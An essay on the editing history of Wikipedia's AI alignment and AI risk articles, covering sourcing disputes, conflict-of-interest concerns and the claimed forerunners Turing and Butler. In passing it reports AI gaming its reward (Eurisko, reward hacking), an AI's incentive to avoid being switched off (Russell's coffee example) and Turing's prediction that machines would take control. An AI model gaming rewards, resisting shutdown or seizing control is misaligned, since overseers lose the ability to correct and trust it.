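The strongest objection came on 8 February, the day after SoerenMind announced that the update was done. The account David Gerard complained that the article relied on many papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work without peer review, and that this made it seem "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed many of these papers and the claims that depended on them, but defended the rest by arguing that some of the field's most respected work was available only on arXiv, including its most cited paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). SoerenMind added that each remaining preprint had a secondary source nearby and came from a leading researcher. SoerenMind named Scott Garrabrant of MIRI as one of these researchers, but his work no longer appears in the reference list.

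The editors also discussed two passages that SoerenMind had removed, including one on kill switches from a section about scepticism. Rolf H Nelson wanted to keep material that documented widely held views, though he noted that he might have written it himself. SoerenMind replied that a new section on off switches covered the same material, and did not strongly oppose restoring the other passage.

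In June 2022, when the article already had its present title, SoerenMind proposed a larger rewrite. The plan began with a short history of the subject, which said alignment had "progressed from philosophical research to technical research and real-world impact". The new version would arrange the research by the problems that current alignment researchers worked on. Two editors replied, but neither commented on the history. Johncdraper, who had just published on one of those problems, asked to see the draft, and Rolf H Nelson suggested a change to related articles.

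In 2023 the organiser of the rewrite announced the result on LessWrong. The organiser named five other contributors and identified two of them as members of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The organiser also credited a copy editor, and LessWrong readers for extensive feedback. The article had attracted about 20,000 readers in the previous month, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had cited it. The organiser preferred Wikipedia to a blog post because it was more credible, and to a paper because it could include videos and illustrations.

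Some of the contributors had ties to the article's sources. One of the five is the lead author of a paper that the article cites four times and lists first under further reading. The article also cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey, six times. The survey's first author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety. Both papers are well known, and an outsider might also have chosen them. A notice on the talk page warns that a contributor may have written one of the article's sources, and cautions experts against giving their own work too much weight.

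The announcement asked anyone who edited the article to follow Wikipedia's rules and use reliable sources. It does not seem to have been canvassing, since it did not ask readers to support one side in a dispute, but it did invite help from people who already thought alignment was important. One commenter seems to have seen the article partly as a way to spread an idea. They recommended putting links to alignment resources in the citations, because citations tend to survive when hostile editors change an article, and estimated a 70% chance that the article would attract at least one determined opponent.

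### The AI safety article

The account Joshuaclymer created the AI safety article in November 2022. In July 2023 the article drew an accusation of astroturfing (disguising an organised campaign as independent support) and a conflict-of-interest tag. The tag warns readers about a contributor's connections but does not establish that anything in the text is wrong.

In its early form, Wikipedia's AI safety article divided research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the same four categories as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A published survey is a reasonable source for such divisions, but a newcomer would probably have taken them for the field's agreed structure, although one group had proposed them the year before. An outsider cannot easily check an author's motives, but the shared categories are evidence of heavy reliance on a single source, not of an organised campaign.

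People close to the field had edited Wikipedia before. A LessWrong user had added AI risk to an existing article, and an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, had drafted an account of existential risk.

### Should experts write these articles?

The best argument for letting researchers write about their own field is that others had tried and found it difficult. In August 2020 WeyerStudentOfAgrippa suggested that SoerenMind start with iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for breaking a hard task into parts that people can evaluate. WeyerStudentOfAgrippa had tried to find good sources and explain it, without success. Rolf H Nelson added that much of the existing text was already too difficult for most readers. SoerenMind had the knowledge and the time, and seems to have done all an expert could under the rules by disclosing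 the relevant connections, posting drafts, and removing sources when another editor objected.

The argument against having experts write the article is that they also decide what counts as important. A "canonical" reference is one that people in a field have agreed to cite, and in 2020 AI alignment was a small, close-knit field. Disclosure does not solve this problem. The other editors could check whether a paper was peer-reviewed, but they were less able to notice that an important paper was missing. In 2022 only two of them responded to a plan for rewriting the whole article.

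This matters more for the history than for the technical sections. A machine learning researcher is well placed to explain iterated amplification, but has no special knowledge of what people in the 1950s or 1960s thought about machines. An article organised around the problems current researchers work on is also likely to include only the older writers who seem to have anticipated those problems. Nobody in the discussions from 2020 to 2022 asked who had first stated the alignment problem. Jamesks came closest in 2023, with the question about the word, but the rewrite was finished by then.

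On balance, the articles are probably better for having been written by experts. More editors with other kinds of knowledge, such as historians of computing, would remedy the narrow choice of precursors, but Wikipedia can't make them contribute.

### Do the source rules explain the choice?

Wikipedia's rules on sources may explain which forerunners these articles name. Wiener published in *Science*, Good in an academic series and Bostrom with Oxford University Press. The singularitarians wrote on mailing lists and personal websites, which editors can seldom cite.

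The alignment article's 194 numbered references give this explanation some support. None is a message from SL4 or any other mailing list. The only MIRI document is a 2016 technical report by Yudkowsky and three others, cited for a sentence about caution under uncertainty. Few of the references are old, and none dates from between Wiener's 1960 article and a 1999 paper on evolutionary computation, so the list does not cover the field's early history in any case.

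But the list also contains a good deal of self-published writing. It includes a 2009 blog post by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, and posts from the personal blogs of the computer scientists David McAllester, Scott Aaronson and Yoshua Bengio. Another post comes from the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. Wikipedia allows some self-published work by acknowledged experts, so a writer's standing can matter more than where the work appeared. Professors and researchers at large AI companies easily qualify as experts. Yudkowsky, who had no university post and published mostly outside journals, was a harder case in 2020, as SoerenMind's "possibly" suggests.

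The references were not carefully compiled either. One, in a passage about changing human values, lists Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who wrote a paper on why AI safety needs social scientists, but gives the title and journal of a physics paper on Ising models. A citation tool probably matched the wrong record, and nobody has corrected it.

Turing and Wiener also complicate the explanation, because some of their words that Wikipedia quotes went unpublished for decades. Turing's 1951 prediction comes from a lecture to a discussion group in Manchester. The existential risk article calls the lecture an article and cites a journal that printed the text in 1996. Wiener's 1949 remark comes from an essay he wrote for *The New York Times*, which did not print extracts until 2013. Both men were famous enough for archives to keep their papers and for editors to publish them long afterwards. The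 source rules therefore favour people who later became important, as well as those who published at the time. Wikipedia's editors could also cite the SL4 emails if a university press published them.

The explanation also fails for Good and Yudkowsky. Good's paper is as respectable a source as Wiener's, yet the alignment article leaves it out. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), published by Oxford University Press. The existential risk article cites that chapter three times in its discussion of anthropomorphism, so its editors accept it as a source and could have used it to fill the gap between 2000 and 2014. They also cite James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) on Good's later change of mind, and the same book has a good deal about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute.

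The rules can explain why the articles don't quote mailing lists, but not why the people who wrote on those lists are missing from the history. The editors' choice of subject probably had more influence, at least on the alignment article. WeyerStudentOfAgrippa and SoerenMind both wanted less about superintelligence, which is the subject of Good's intelligence explosion argument.

When SoerenMind made the first proposal for the alignment article in August 2020, WeyerStudentOfAgrippa initially recommended rewriting and retitling "Friendly artificial intelligence", an existing article about the idea that Yudkowsky had named. Much of the old text could have gone into a history section. Later that evening WeyerStudentOfAgrippa decided that it might be simpler to update the article on the control problem, and SoerenMind did so. Under the earlier plan, Wikipedia's article on AI alignment would probably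 have had a history section with Yudkowsky near the beginning.

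## Disputes on Wikipedia over fringe status, titles and scope

WeyerStudentOfAgrippa took less than two hours to give up the plan to rewrite "Friendly artificial intelligence". Most arguments over Wikipedia's AI risk articles have lasted much longer. Since 2015, editors have disagreed about whether AI risk is a fringe idea, what to call the articles, which to merge and which sources to accept. Few of these arguments were about history, but a new title or a stricter rule on sources can change whom a history mentions, even when nobody intends that.

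### Is AI risk a fringe idea?

In 2015–16 David Gerard argued on the talk page of the existential risk article that the thesis was fringe but notable, which on Wikipedia means it had received enough outside attention to deserve an article. His position would have kept the article, but as an account of a minority view. Rolf H Nelson replied by citing the scientists who supported the thesis and its press coverage.

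The press coverage cited in this answer showed that the subject was notable, which Gerard had already accepted. The fringe guideline is about an idea's standing among scholars in its field, so only the scientific supporters counted against the charge.

In a version of the article from 2018 or later, Wikipedia's editors quoted an April 2016 warning in the journal *Nature* that machines might improve themselves "beyond our control", which is hard to reconcile with calling the idea fringe. They also quoted a 2015 open letter on AI, whose signatories included the president of the main society of AI researchers and the founders of DeepMind. The letter is weaker evidence against fringe status because, in the quoted passage, the signatories ask for AI that is "robust and beneficial" and don't mention extinction. One of them was Yann LeCun, whom the editors list as a sceptic in the article's opening.

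In February 2016 editors fought over the article's criticism section. A separate section makes critics easy to find, but it can leave only supporters' views in the rest of the article. The version from 2018 or later has no section with that name and puts critics beside the claims they dispute. For example, LeCun's point about self-preservation comes just before Stuart Russell's reply, and readers get more from this exchange than from a list of critics at the end. Russell replies that a machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it's dead, so it has a reason to stay switched on whatever its goal.

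One editor alleged canvassing on Facebook, but even if the allegation was accurate, it doesn't show that the canvassing changed the article. Another objection was to the word "eschatology", which usually means religious teaching about the end of the world. The word makes a claim about computers sound like prophecy, so it can suggest that the claim is fringe without anyone having to show what scholars think.

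The charge of narrowness came up again on the talk page of the alignment article. In June 2022 SoerenMind described alignment as "an emerging mainstream research area", and neither of the editors who replied objected. The following May Jamesks called it "only a specific theory of technology and society used by a small group". By 2025 the article cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies, as a copy in AviationSafetyX Wiki's *AI alignment* shows. On that evidence, the general claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic is disputed but no longer fringe as the guideline defines it.

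Editors who accept that a view is mainstream can still disagree about how much space to give it. In 2024 they argued over a table of estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Due weight is hard to apply to such a table because the choice of whose estimates to include shapes the overall impression, even if every figure has a good source.

### What each title lets in

In 2016 editors rejected a proposal to rename the existential risk article "Unfriendly artificial intelligence". Editors later changed "advanced AI" in the article's title to "artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that can do most mental work as well as people can, and then to "artificial intelligence". Meanwhile, the article on alignment had replaced the one on the "AI control problem".

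Each of these names suits some forerunners better than others.

| Title | Forerunner who fits it best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Unfriendly artificial intelligence" (rejected) | Eliezer Yudkowsky | The title reverses Yudkowsky's own term, "friendly AI" |
| "Existential risk from artificial general intelligence" | I. J. Good | Good's machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity |
| "Existential risk from artificial intelligence" | Samuel Butler or Alan Turing | Both foresaw machines ruling over people |
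| "AI control problem" | Turing or Good | Turing predicted that machines would take control, and Good hoped they would explain how to control them |
| "AI alignment" | Norbert Wiener | Wiener wrote about the purpose that people put into a machine |

The titles have constrained editors less than this suggests. The history already began with Butler when the title was about artificial general intelligence, a concept nobody had in 1863. The broader title that followed leaves room for Wiener, but the article still doesn't mention him. The change from "control" to "alignment" probably mattered more, because SoerenMind used it as a reason to rewrite the text. In June 2022 SoerenMind noted on Wikipedia that much of the article still suited its old title, and planned to make alignment the main focus of the opening and the problem description.

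The rules were little help in choosing between names. When SoerenMind first proposed an alignment article in 2020, Nelson observed that good sources supported conflicting terms, so editors would have to use their own judgement. To decide whether to split an article in two, he suggested asking whether any reader would know to read one and not the other.

Several pairs of articles would have failed that test. By August 2020 a proposal to merge "Friendly artificial intelligence" into the article on the control problem had been open for a year. A series of merger proposals between 2016 and 2022 ended with separate articles that excerpt one another. Wikipedia has a tool that displays a passage from one article inside another, so a later change to the original passage appears in both. This saves editors from maintaining two accounts of the same thing, but a mistake or a questionable choice of forerunner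 can also appear on several pages that look independent.

Editors also argued about what an article should cover. In April 2020, for example, they debated where to put the "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a system that would watch over humanity and hold back more dangerous machines. Nelson wanted it in the article on regulation because it would need either unusual cooperation between governments or someone imposing it without permission. Johncdraper thought it was partly technical but was happy to move it, and WeyerStudentOfAgrippa agreed.

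In August 2022, an unregistered user offered a story written by one of OpenAI's language models as an actual example of the alignment problem. The user had asked the model for a story about a paraplegic turtle whose crazy aunt wants to kill him. Another unregistered user replied that the story was merely unexpected output with little impact, and that it would confuse readers. The second user was right, and the model had also done what it was asked to do.

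### Warnings or failures?

A 2023 merger raised a more serious question about scope. Nelson had created the article "Misaligned goals in artificial intelligence", which collected examples of alleged past misalignment. In April the account Ipatrol proposed merging it into "AI alignment", because the two articles covered substantially the same subject but were not connected.

Most of those who replied agreed. Alenoach worried that the extra material would make the alignment article bloated and harder to read. Ain92 suggested a separate article for reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An unregistered user opposed the merger, arguing that present problems deserved an article apart from speculation about future ones. Nelson had no strong opinion. In December Klbrain closed the discussion in favour of giving reward hacking its own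 article, as Ain92 had suggested, and merging the rest into "AI alignment".

The unregistered user had a point that bears on where histories begin. Histories of AI safety usually begin with someone who warned about machines, but a history of misaligned goals could begin with a machine that went wrong. The older existential risk article describes a candidate from 1982, Eurisko, a program that rewarded its own internal processes for creating valuable concepts. The process that earned the most reward had created none and got itself credited with other processes' concepts. Someone who starts with Eurisko will think of misalignment as an engineering fault that programmers discovered by accident, and won't need Butler, Turing or Wiener to introduce it.

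The name "AI safety" raises a similar difficulty, because "safety" in ordinary English includes protecting workers from machines. In 2024 editors asked whether workplace hazards belonged in the article. Under the ordinary meaning, the history might begin in 1979, when an industrial robot struck and killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. The article's history omits that year, so in practice it follows a narrower meaning of safety.

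### Which sources count

In August 2020, Nelson proposed a compromise over citing a self-published paper on reward modelling, a way of training AI from people's judgements. Nelson accepted the paper as a source for uncontroversial information, because its authors were acknowledged experts, and for its survey of other people's approaches. Editors would need a secondary source for the paper's own approach. David Gerard's complaint about arXiv papers reopened the question in February 2021.

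This is a sensible way to stop researchers from using Wikipedia to promote their own methods, but it does less to control how they describe their field. An account of who started a subject often looks like uncontroversial background, especially to people who all learned it from the same few papers.

By the end of February 2021 the article had a banner warning of unreliable sources. SoerenMind had asked Gerard to name the three to five most problematic preprints that remained, but Gerard did not answer there. On 28 February SoerenMind said they planned to remove the banner in a week if nobody commented further.

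Notes in a draft on Wikipedia set out a stricter sourcing practice for the later rewrite. Unreviewed papers would support only claims that also had a secondary source, such as a survey, a book or a news article. As a small exception, a researcher's own writing would be enough to support an easily verifiable claim that the researcher had pointed out the risks of unaligned AI.

That exception probably explains several of the personal blogs among the alignment article's references, since they belong to people in its list of computer scientists who have warned about AI. The exception is reasonable for establishing what someone thinks, and Scott Aaronson's blog is excellent evidence of his views. But a warning in someone's own words can't show that it was important or that anybody else learned from it, which is what a reader wants to know about a forerunner such as Turing.

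In late 2026 the article had two maintenance notices, one about the reliability of some sources and the other about the writing style. Neither was in the 2025 copy, so editors probably added them later. Such notices don't usually identify a particular source or passage, and an editor can add one without starting a discussion. The blogs, the Alignment Forum post and the reference that credits a physics paper to the wrong authors would justify the first notice. The style notice is harder to explain, though the opening paragraphs are largely lists of research topics and eminent people.

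### A rival history on its own page

The argument over TESCREAL came closer than any of these to being a dispute about origins. TESCREAL is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use for seven ideologies they regard as connected, including singularitarianism and effective altruism. In November 2023 a deletion discussion ended with a consensus to merge the article into Gebru's biography, according to a notice on Wikipedia's *Talk:Timnit Gebru*. By July 2024 TESCREAL had a separate article again. Wikipedia's *TESCREAL* introduced the term as a neologism that Gebru and Torres had "proposed and advocated".

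The choice of page affects how readers understand the idea. In a biography, the idea appears as one person's opinion, and readers can easily miss Torres's part in it. Wikipedia also requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims about living people that lack good sources. A separate article has room for the term's origin, other people's use of it and criticism. Calling the term a "neologism" is fair, but it also implies that the term may not last.

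People who trace today's AI debate to the singularitarians and related movements could present that history in the separate article. The history on the existential risk page was not expanded to include those movements, and it still has its gap between 2000 and 2014. Wikipedia's editors can put a rival history on its own page without changing the existing one. In 2024 the site also gained an article on the academic field of "Existential risk studies", where editors can cover part of the same history.

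### The nomination of "Inner alignment"

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on, including in situations unlike its training. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right objective. On 25 June 2025 the account Elestrophe nominated Wikipedia's article on inner alignment for deletion. The debate, recorded in *Articles for deletion/Inner alignment* (2025), began with the article's sources, which were LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, an educational site called AISafety.info, and posts on Medium and LinkedIn. Elestrophe had searched for reliable secondary sources and found none.

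Several editors wanted to keep the article. A. B. found more than 300 results on Google Scholar and added a paper from the journal *Scientific Reports*. Very Polite Person argued that bad writing is no reason to delete an article if good sources exist elsewhere, which is Wikipedia's usual approach. Southernhemisphere acknowledged that the discussion had begun on forums, but said the term had since appeared in peer-reviewed work.

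Foxtrot620 went further, arguing that AI was advancing faster than scholars could study it, so Wikipedia had some room for articles that were not yet fully sourced. Stepwise Continuous Dysfunction replied that this would break the rule against original research. The reply was correct, and Foxtrot620's argument would apply to almost any new idea whose supporters think it urgent.

Stepwise Continuous Dysfunction also called the article "an advertisement for an ideology", and Jujodon thought it looked like covert advertising for AISafety.info. Neither editor showed who had written the text or why. Simonm223 thought the topic might well generate reliable sources in time but had not yet, and that the article should go back to being a draft.

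David Gerard removed every paragraph that relied on blogs or preprints or had no source, which left three paragraphs and two citations. Southernhemisphere protested that inner alignment was crucial to preventing human extinction. This was a poor defence because it let Gerard invoke the fringe rule. Gerard replied that if the claim was that language models would end humanity, the article needed much stronger sources, and asked for some on Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories. Southernhemisphere answered that the article made no such claim and only reported that some researchers saw inner alignment as a possible contributor to AI risk.

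Ten years after the first argument, the two sides still disagreed about what counts as evidence of acceptance. Foxtrot620 pointed out that essentially every company working towards artificial general intelligence had a team on catastrophic risk. Alpha3031 replied that companies would have such teams for publicity even if they didn't believe in the risk. This is a good reason to discount the teams, but a weaker reason to discount Hinton or Bengio, whom nobody in the exchange mentioned.

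In any case, the fringe question could not decide the nomination. A concept can belong to a respectable field and still have too little written about it for an encyclopedia article. The useful work came on 28 June, when Elestrophe went through six of the papers that the article cited or that others had suggested:

- The *Scientific Reports* paper dealt with the subject directly. It proved that no general procedure can determine whether an AI model has an arbitrary property of this kind. Elestrophe recognised the result as Rice's theorem, which was 74 years old, but accepted the paper as support for the definition.
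- A conference paper used "inner" and "outer alignment" for two stages in adapting a language model, which seems to be a different meaning.
- An article in a futures journal reported a survey in which participants rated the likelihood and impact of various developments, inner alignment among them.
- The other three barely used the term. One had it in a single sentence about somebody else's survey, one defined it and moved on, and one had it in a footnote.

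The article based two paragraphs on the single sentence. It based another two on the paper with the footnote, using examples that the paper did not connect with inner alignment. Elestrophe thought this was original synthesis. Simonm223 praised the review, as did A. B., who had voted to keep the article. A. B. now thought many people would call the topic notable but the article "trash", and suggested merging it into "AI alignment". Such debates normally run for at least a week, so this one had several days left.

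The review shows that a count of search results is worth little. But the standard is difficult to apply in a field like this. Stepwise Continuous Dysfunction discounted one paper partly because its lead author had been at OpenAI, and so might exaggerate a danger in a way that flattered the technology. Wikipedia does want independent sources, and the suspicion isn't absurd. However, many of the people who write about inner alignment in any depth work at AI companies or safety organisations, and outsiders mostly mention it in passing, so the sources with enough detail were often not independent.

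### Effects on the accounts of origins

The cuts to this article changed its account of where the idea came from. Before the nomination, Wikipedia's *Inner alignment* credited a "widely cited paper" with introducing the concept, presumably "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 preprint by Evan Hubinger and four others. In a version from the time of the debate, its opening mentioned no such paper, and the section on theoretical foundations began with a 2025 study that used Rice's theorem. The earlier origin was lost as editors removed weak sources; nobody had argued that the idea dated from 2025.

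Larger articles are less vulnerable to this, because books and journals have covered their early figures. Even so, the history in the existential risk article has changed substantially since a version from 2018 or later. That version mentioned Turing only in passing, together with Marvin Minsky, but Turing now comes second, ahead of Good. Editors have also removed a long passage from Butler's novel *Erewhon* and a private 2009 conference of AI experts, which was the only event listed between Joy's essay and Bostrom's book.

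Yudkowsky's name has also disappeared from the main text. It used to appear in a passage on Asimov's laws of robotics, where Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited his work to argue that machines would need to learn human values over time. These changes may have come from ordinary editing. The disputes of 2015–16 were mainly about the standing of the thesis and its critics, and they give no obvious reason for promoting Turing or dropping the conference.

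The alignment article's starting point has hardly changed. The 2025 copy and the late 2026 version introduce Wiener's sentence in the same way and list the same computer scientists who have warned about AI. Editors argued mostly about how much space to give sceptics and how to support technical claims, and the arguments about sceptics changed the article less than one might expect. In March 2023 an unregistered user pointed out that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the article listed as a sceptic, had written that the only solution to the long-term risk was to build machines with "consensus human values". The user thought Marcus was better described as a moderate who worried about alignment. The article still listed him as a sceptic in late 2026.

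## Beginning with Turing, or with the stories before him

Histories of AI safety that include Turing rely on different texts. *Timeline of AI safety* has a row for his 1950 paper, while Wikipedia's editors quote a lecture and a radio talk from 1951. The paper is mainly about whether machines can think, and Turing's predictions about machines taking over are in the lecture and the talk instead.

### What Turing wrote about danger

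In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He answered nine objections. One, the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so people should hope that nobody can build them. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than a refutation. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it. Today's safety researchers treat this as a serious problem, but Turing mentioned it only as a feature of such machines. He ended the paper by hoping that machines would compete with people in every purely intellectual field.

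The 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", mostly argues against the common belief that you cannot make a machine think for you. Turing discussed the danger only at the end, where he supposed that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, though he thought this fear was probably mistaken because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand the machines. But the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

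Turing's radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" aired on 15 May 1951. According to an introduction to *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, it was mainly meant to defend describing computers as brains. Turing also asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if people could keep the machine subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, but thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

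Another remark in the same talk is closer to the alignment problem. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes Turing's reply from the BBC's transcript. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but said they need not know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". He used the point to argue that a machine could be original, and did not present it as a warning.

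### Who could have heard or read it

The radio talk was on the Third Programme, the BBC's service for serious music and talks, and had a fair-sized audience. Jones gives an estimate of around 90,000 listeners for one of the service's broadcasts in 1949. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* puts the figure at about 100,000, roughly a third of them working class. Nobody kept a recording. Jones found only one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not because he found it frightening.

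The script remained unpublished until 1999, according to an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)* in the collection *The Essential Turing*.

It's less clear how many people first heard the lecture, or exactly when. Turing gave it to the '51 Society in Manchester. In an introduction to Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, the philosopher Jack Copeland describes the society as a discussion programme on the BBC's Home Service, in which a panel responded to a guest's talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. But the Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for two of the typescripts, *AMT/B/4*, mentions only a lecture and dates it "c. 1951". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges lists it separately from Turing's broadcasts on his website, *The Alan Turing Internet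 Scrapbook*.

Wikipedia cites a 1996 printing of the lecture, but the text was published earlier. Turing's mother, Sara, included it in her memoir of him, as Hodges notes in *A full listing of Turing's papers*. The memoir came out in 1959, six years before Good wrote about the intelligence explosion. It was an obscure place for a prediction about humanity's future, but a determined reader could have found it.

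### What the two wikis made of these texts

The Turing footnote in Wikipedia's alignment article cites the archive's typescript of the lecture and the script of the radio talk, not the 1950 paper. The quotations are accurate, but the editors shortened the radio passage. They kept Turing's anxiety about the danger but cut the part where he called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could take up to a thousand years to arrive.

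The footnote is meant to support Turing's place in the article's list of people who have warned about misaligned AI, but neither passage is about misaligned goals. Turing's machines take control because they are cleverer than people, don't die and can confer with one another, and he did not discuss what their makers wanted them to do. He anticipated the worry about control, but these passages are weak evidence that he anticipated the worry about alignment.

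*Timeline of AI safety* has the opposite problem, because its row on Turing covers the test, its use in measuring AI progress and its place in popular culture, but doesn't mention danger. The timeline restores a paper that Luke Muehlhauser excluded in 2012, but omits the 1951 texts that would have justified including Turing.

### The founder's warning

The case for starting with Turing rests on his role as a founder of the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, his claim that a properly programmed computer could rival the brain founded the research programme of artificial intelligence. If he also expected machines to take control, and said so four years before anyone proposed the name "artificial intelligence", then the worry is as old as the discipline, and outsiders did not bring it in later from science fiction or the internet. That makes him an especially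 good starting point for anyone trying to show that AI risk is not a fringe idea.

Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *Human Compatible*, in discussing what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas now depend on humans for their survival because humans are more intelligent, and people could end up in the same position with machines. Journalists use Turing in a similar way. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports Sir John Turing's argument that nobody could pull the plug on a machine that had already spread across the internet, and then quotes the 1951 prediction. The prediction adds nothing to the nephew's argument except his uncle's authority. (Turing himself had at least considered switching the power off.)

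Turing's repeated attention to the subject outside the lecture also supports this case. In a 1948 report, he had already noted people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He returned to the subject in 1950, and twice more in 1951.

But Turing's main target in these passages was people who refused to believe in intelligent machines. In his 1948 report, he dismissed their objections as "purely emotional". The "very real danger" he described in a 1947 talk to the London Mathematical Society was that the experts who programmed computers might refuse to let the machines take over their work, and would hide behind "well chosen gibberish". His 1951 remarks about intellectuals losing their jobs continue the same joke.

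Scholars have disagreed about how seriously to take Turing. Copeland called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), took Turing to be gently mocking the fear of runaway machines, though with a serious edge. She points out that Turing, Butler and the physicist Stephen Hawking all wrote or spoke of machines superseding people. Turing probably believed the prediction, since he gave reasons for it and repeated it to different audiences. There is much less evidence that he thought anyone should work on preventing that outcome.

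His critics were more alarmed. In June 1949, Turing told *The Times* that the Manchester computer was "only a foretaste of what is to come". Three days later the paper printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from the programme. Trethowan added that even materialists would have to guard against hostile machines, as the people in *Erewhon* had done. Turing ended his lecture with the same novel about two years later. Trethowan has no row in the timeline, and a monk who objected to the research is a less useful ancestor than the man who started it. But a historian looking for someone who warned the public about computers and wanted others to act would find a better claimant in Trethowan than in Turing.

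*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) opens its account of early ideas with Turing's 1950 paper. It quotes his admission that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on whether machines could think, and his defence of conjectures as a source of "useful lines of research". Turing appears here as an example of honest speculation rather than as a warning. Later researchers would replace that speculation with more rigorous work. In Russell's account, Turing saw the danger clearly and his successors neglected it, whereas in Burden et al.'s, the early thinkers saw it dimly and the field matured.

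### Butler's machines

Turing referred to Butler, whose 1863 essay in a New Zealand newspaper predicted that machines would become supreme because they were developing much faster than animals. Butler expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country has destroyed its machines because it feared them.

Butler and Turing are an exception in the early history of AI safety, much of which consists of people who had similar ideas without any sign that one learned from another. Turing named *Erewhon* in the lecture and had already listed it in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. His mother, Sara Turing, recalled in *Alan M. Turing* that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. One of Turing's closest friends, Nicholas Furbank, published a book on Butler in 1948. The timeline has rows for both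 men but doesn't connect them, because it omits the lecture.

What Turing took from Butler is less clear. If his mother was right, reading a story about the danger of machines made him want to build one. He repeated Butler's prediction but showed no interest in the war on machines that Butler's essay had recommended. Both men liked irony, and critics have long read *Erewhon* as a satire on Victorian England, so it would be rash to treat either as a straightforward prophet.

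People also return to Butler because of modern worries. The blog Rough Type reprinted the whole 1863 essay, which it misdated to 1865, because new predictions about artificial intelligence had made it seem more relevant than ever. Butler's prominence today is therefore partly a result of the current debate, and is not evidence that he helped cause it.

### An old fear

*Timeline of AI safety* goes back further, to the Golem of Chełm and *Frankenstein* (1818). After Butler, it returns to fiction with *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that gave English the word "robot". Listed together, these stories look like expressions of one fear that people have had for centuries. Before discussing Turing, Burden et al. explicitly write that humans have long feared their creations turning against them, citing *Frankenstein*, Asimov and Butler, and they call the alignment problem a refinement of that concern.

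These stories are about different problems. The golem takes orders too literally and is hard to switch off, so it resembles a problem in alignment. Mary Shelley's creature is not a machine and has no instructions to misunderstand. It turns on Frankenstein after he abandons it to a life of loneliness and rejection. The robots in *R.U.R.*, whose name comes from a Czech word for forced labour, are artificial workers made of living matter who revolt against their masters. A reader could reasonably take *Frankenstein* as a story about neglecting a child and *R.U.R.* as one about exploiting workers, and they count as early works on AI safety only when someone lists them as such.

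Supporters and sceptics can both use such a list. Supporters can say that people noticed long ago how easily a powerful servant could escape its master, and that computers have finally made the problem real. Sceptics can reply that people have always told stories like this, and that the latest version borrows the language of science. The astronomer Martin Rees similarly compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect Christ to take believers up to heaven. Burden et al., who report the comparison, call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" for ideas that had no formal theory or observations behind them.

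The age of the fear doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. If people tend to fear their creations whatever those creations are like, their fear of AI is poor evidence of danger. But an old fear can still be justified, and finding out requires studying the machines. A list that begins with the golem makes the worry feel familiar, which may persuade some readers and put off others, but familiarity isn't a reason to accept or reject the worry.

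A history that starts with fiction also has no obvious earliest point. Russell explains alignment with the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. The Greek writer Lucian told a version of the apprentice story in the second century, about fifteen hundred years before the date in the row for the golem, and Midas is older still. If a story only has to resemble the alignment problem, the history of AI safety could begin almost anywhere in ancient literature.

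Turing also fits awkwardly at the end of this tradition, because he saw its ancient fear as one of the prejudices that stood in the way of his research. His 1948 report listed the religious belief that building intelligent machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". Shelley had also referred to Prometheus in her subtitle for *Frankenstein*, *The Modern Prometheus*.

### Did Turing begin anything?

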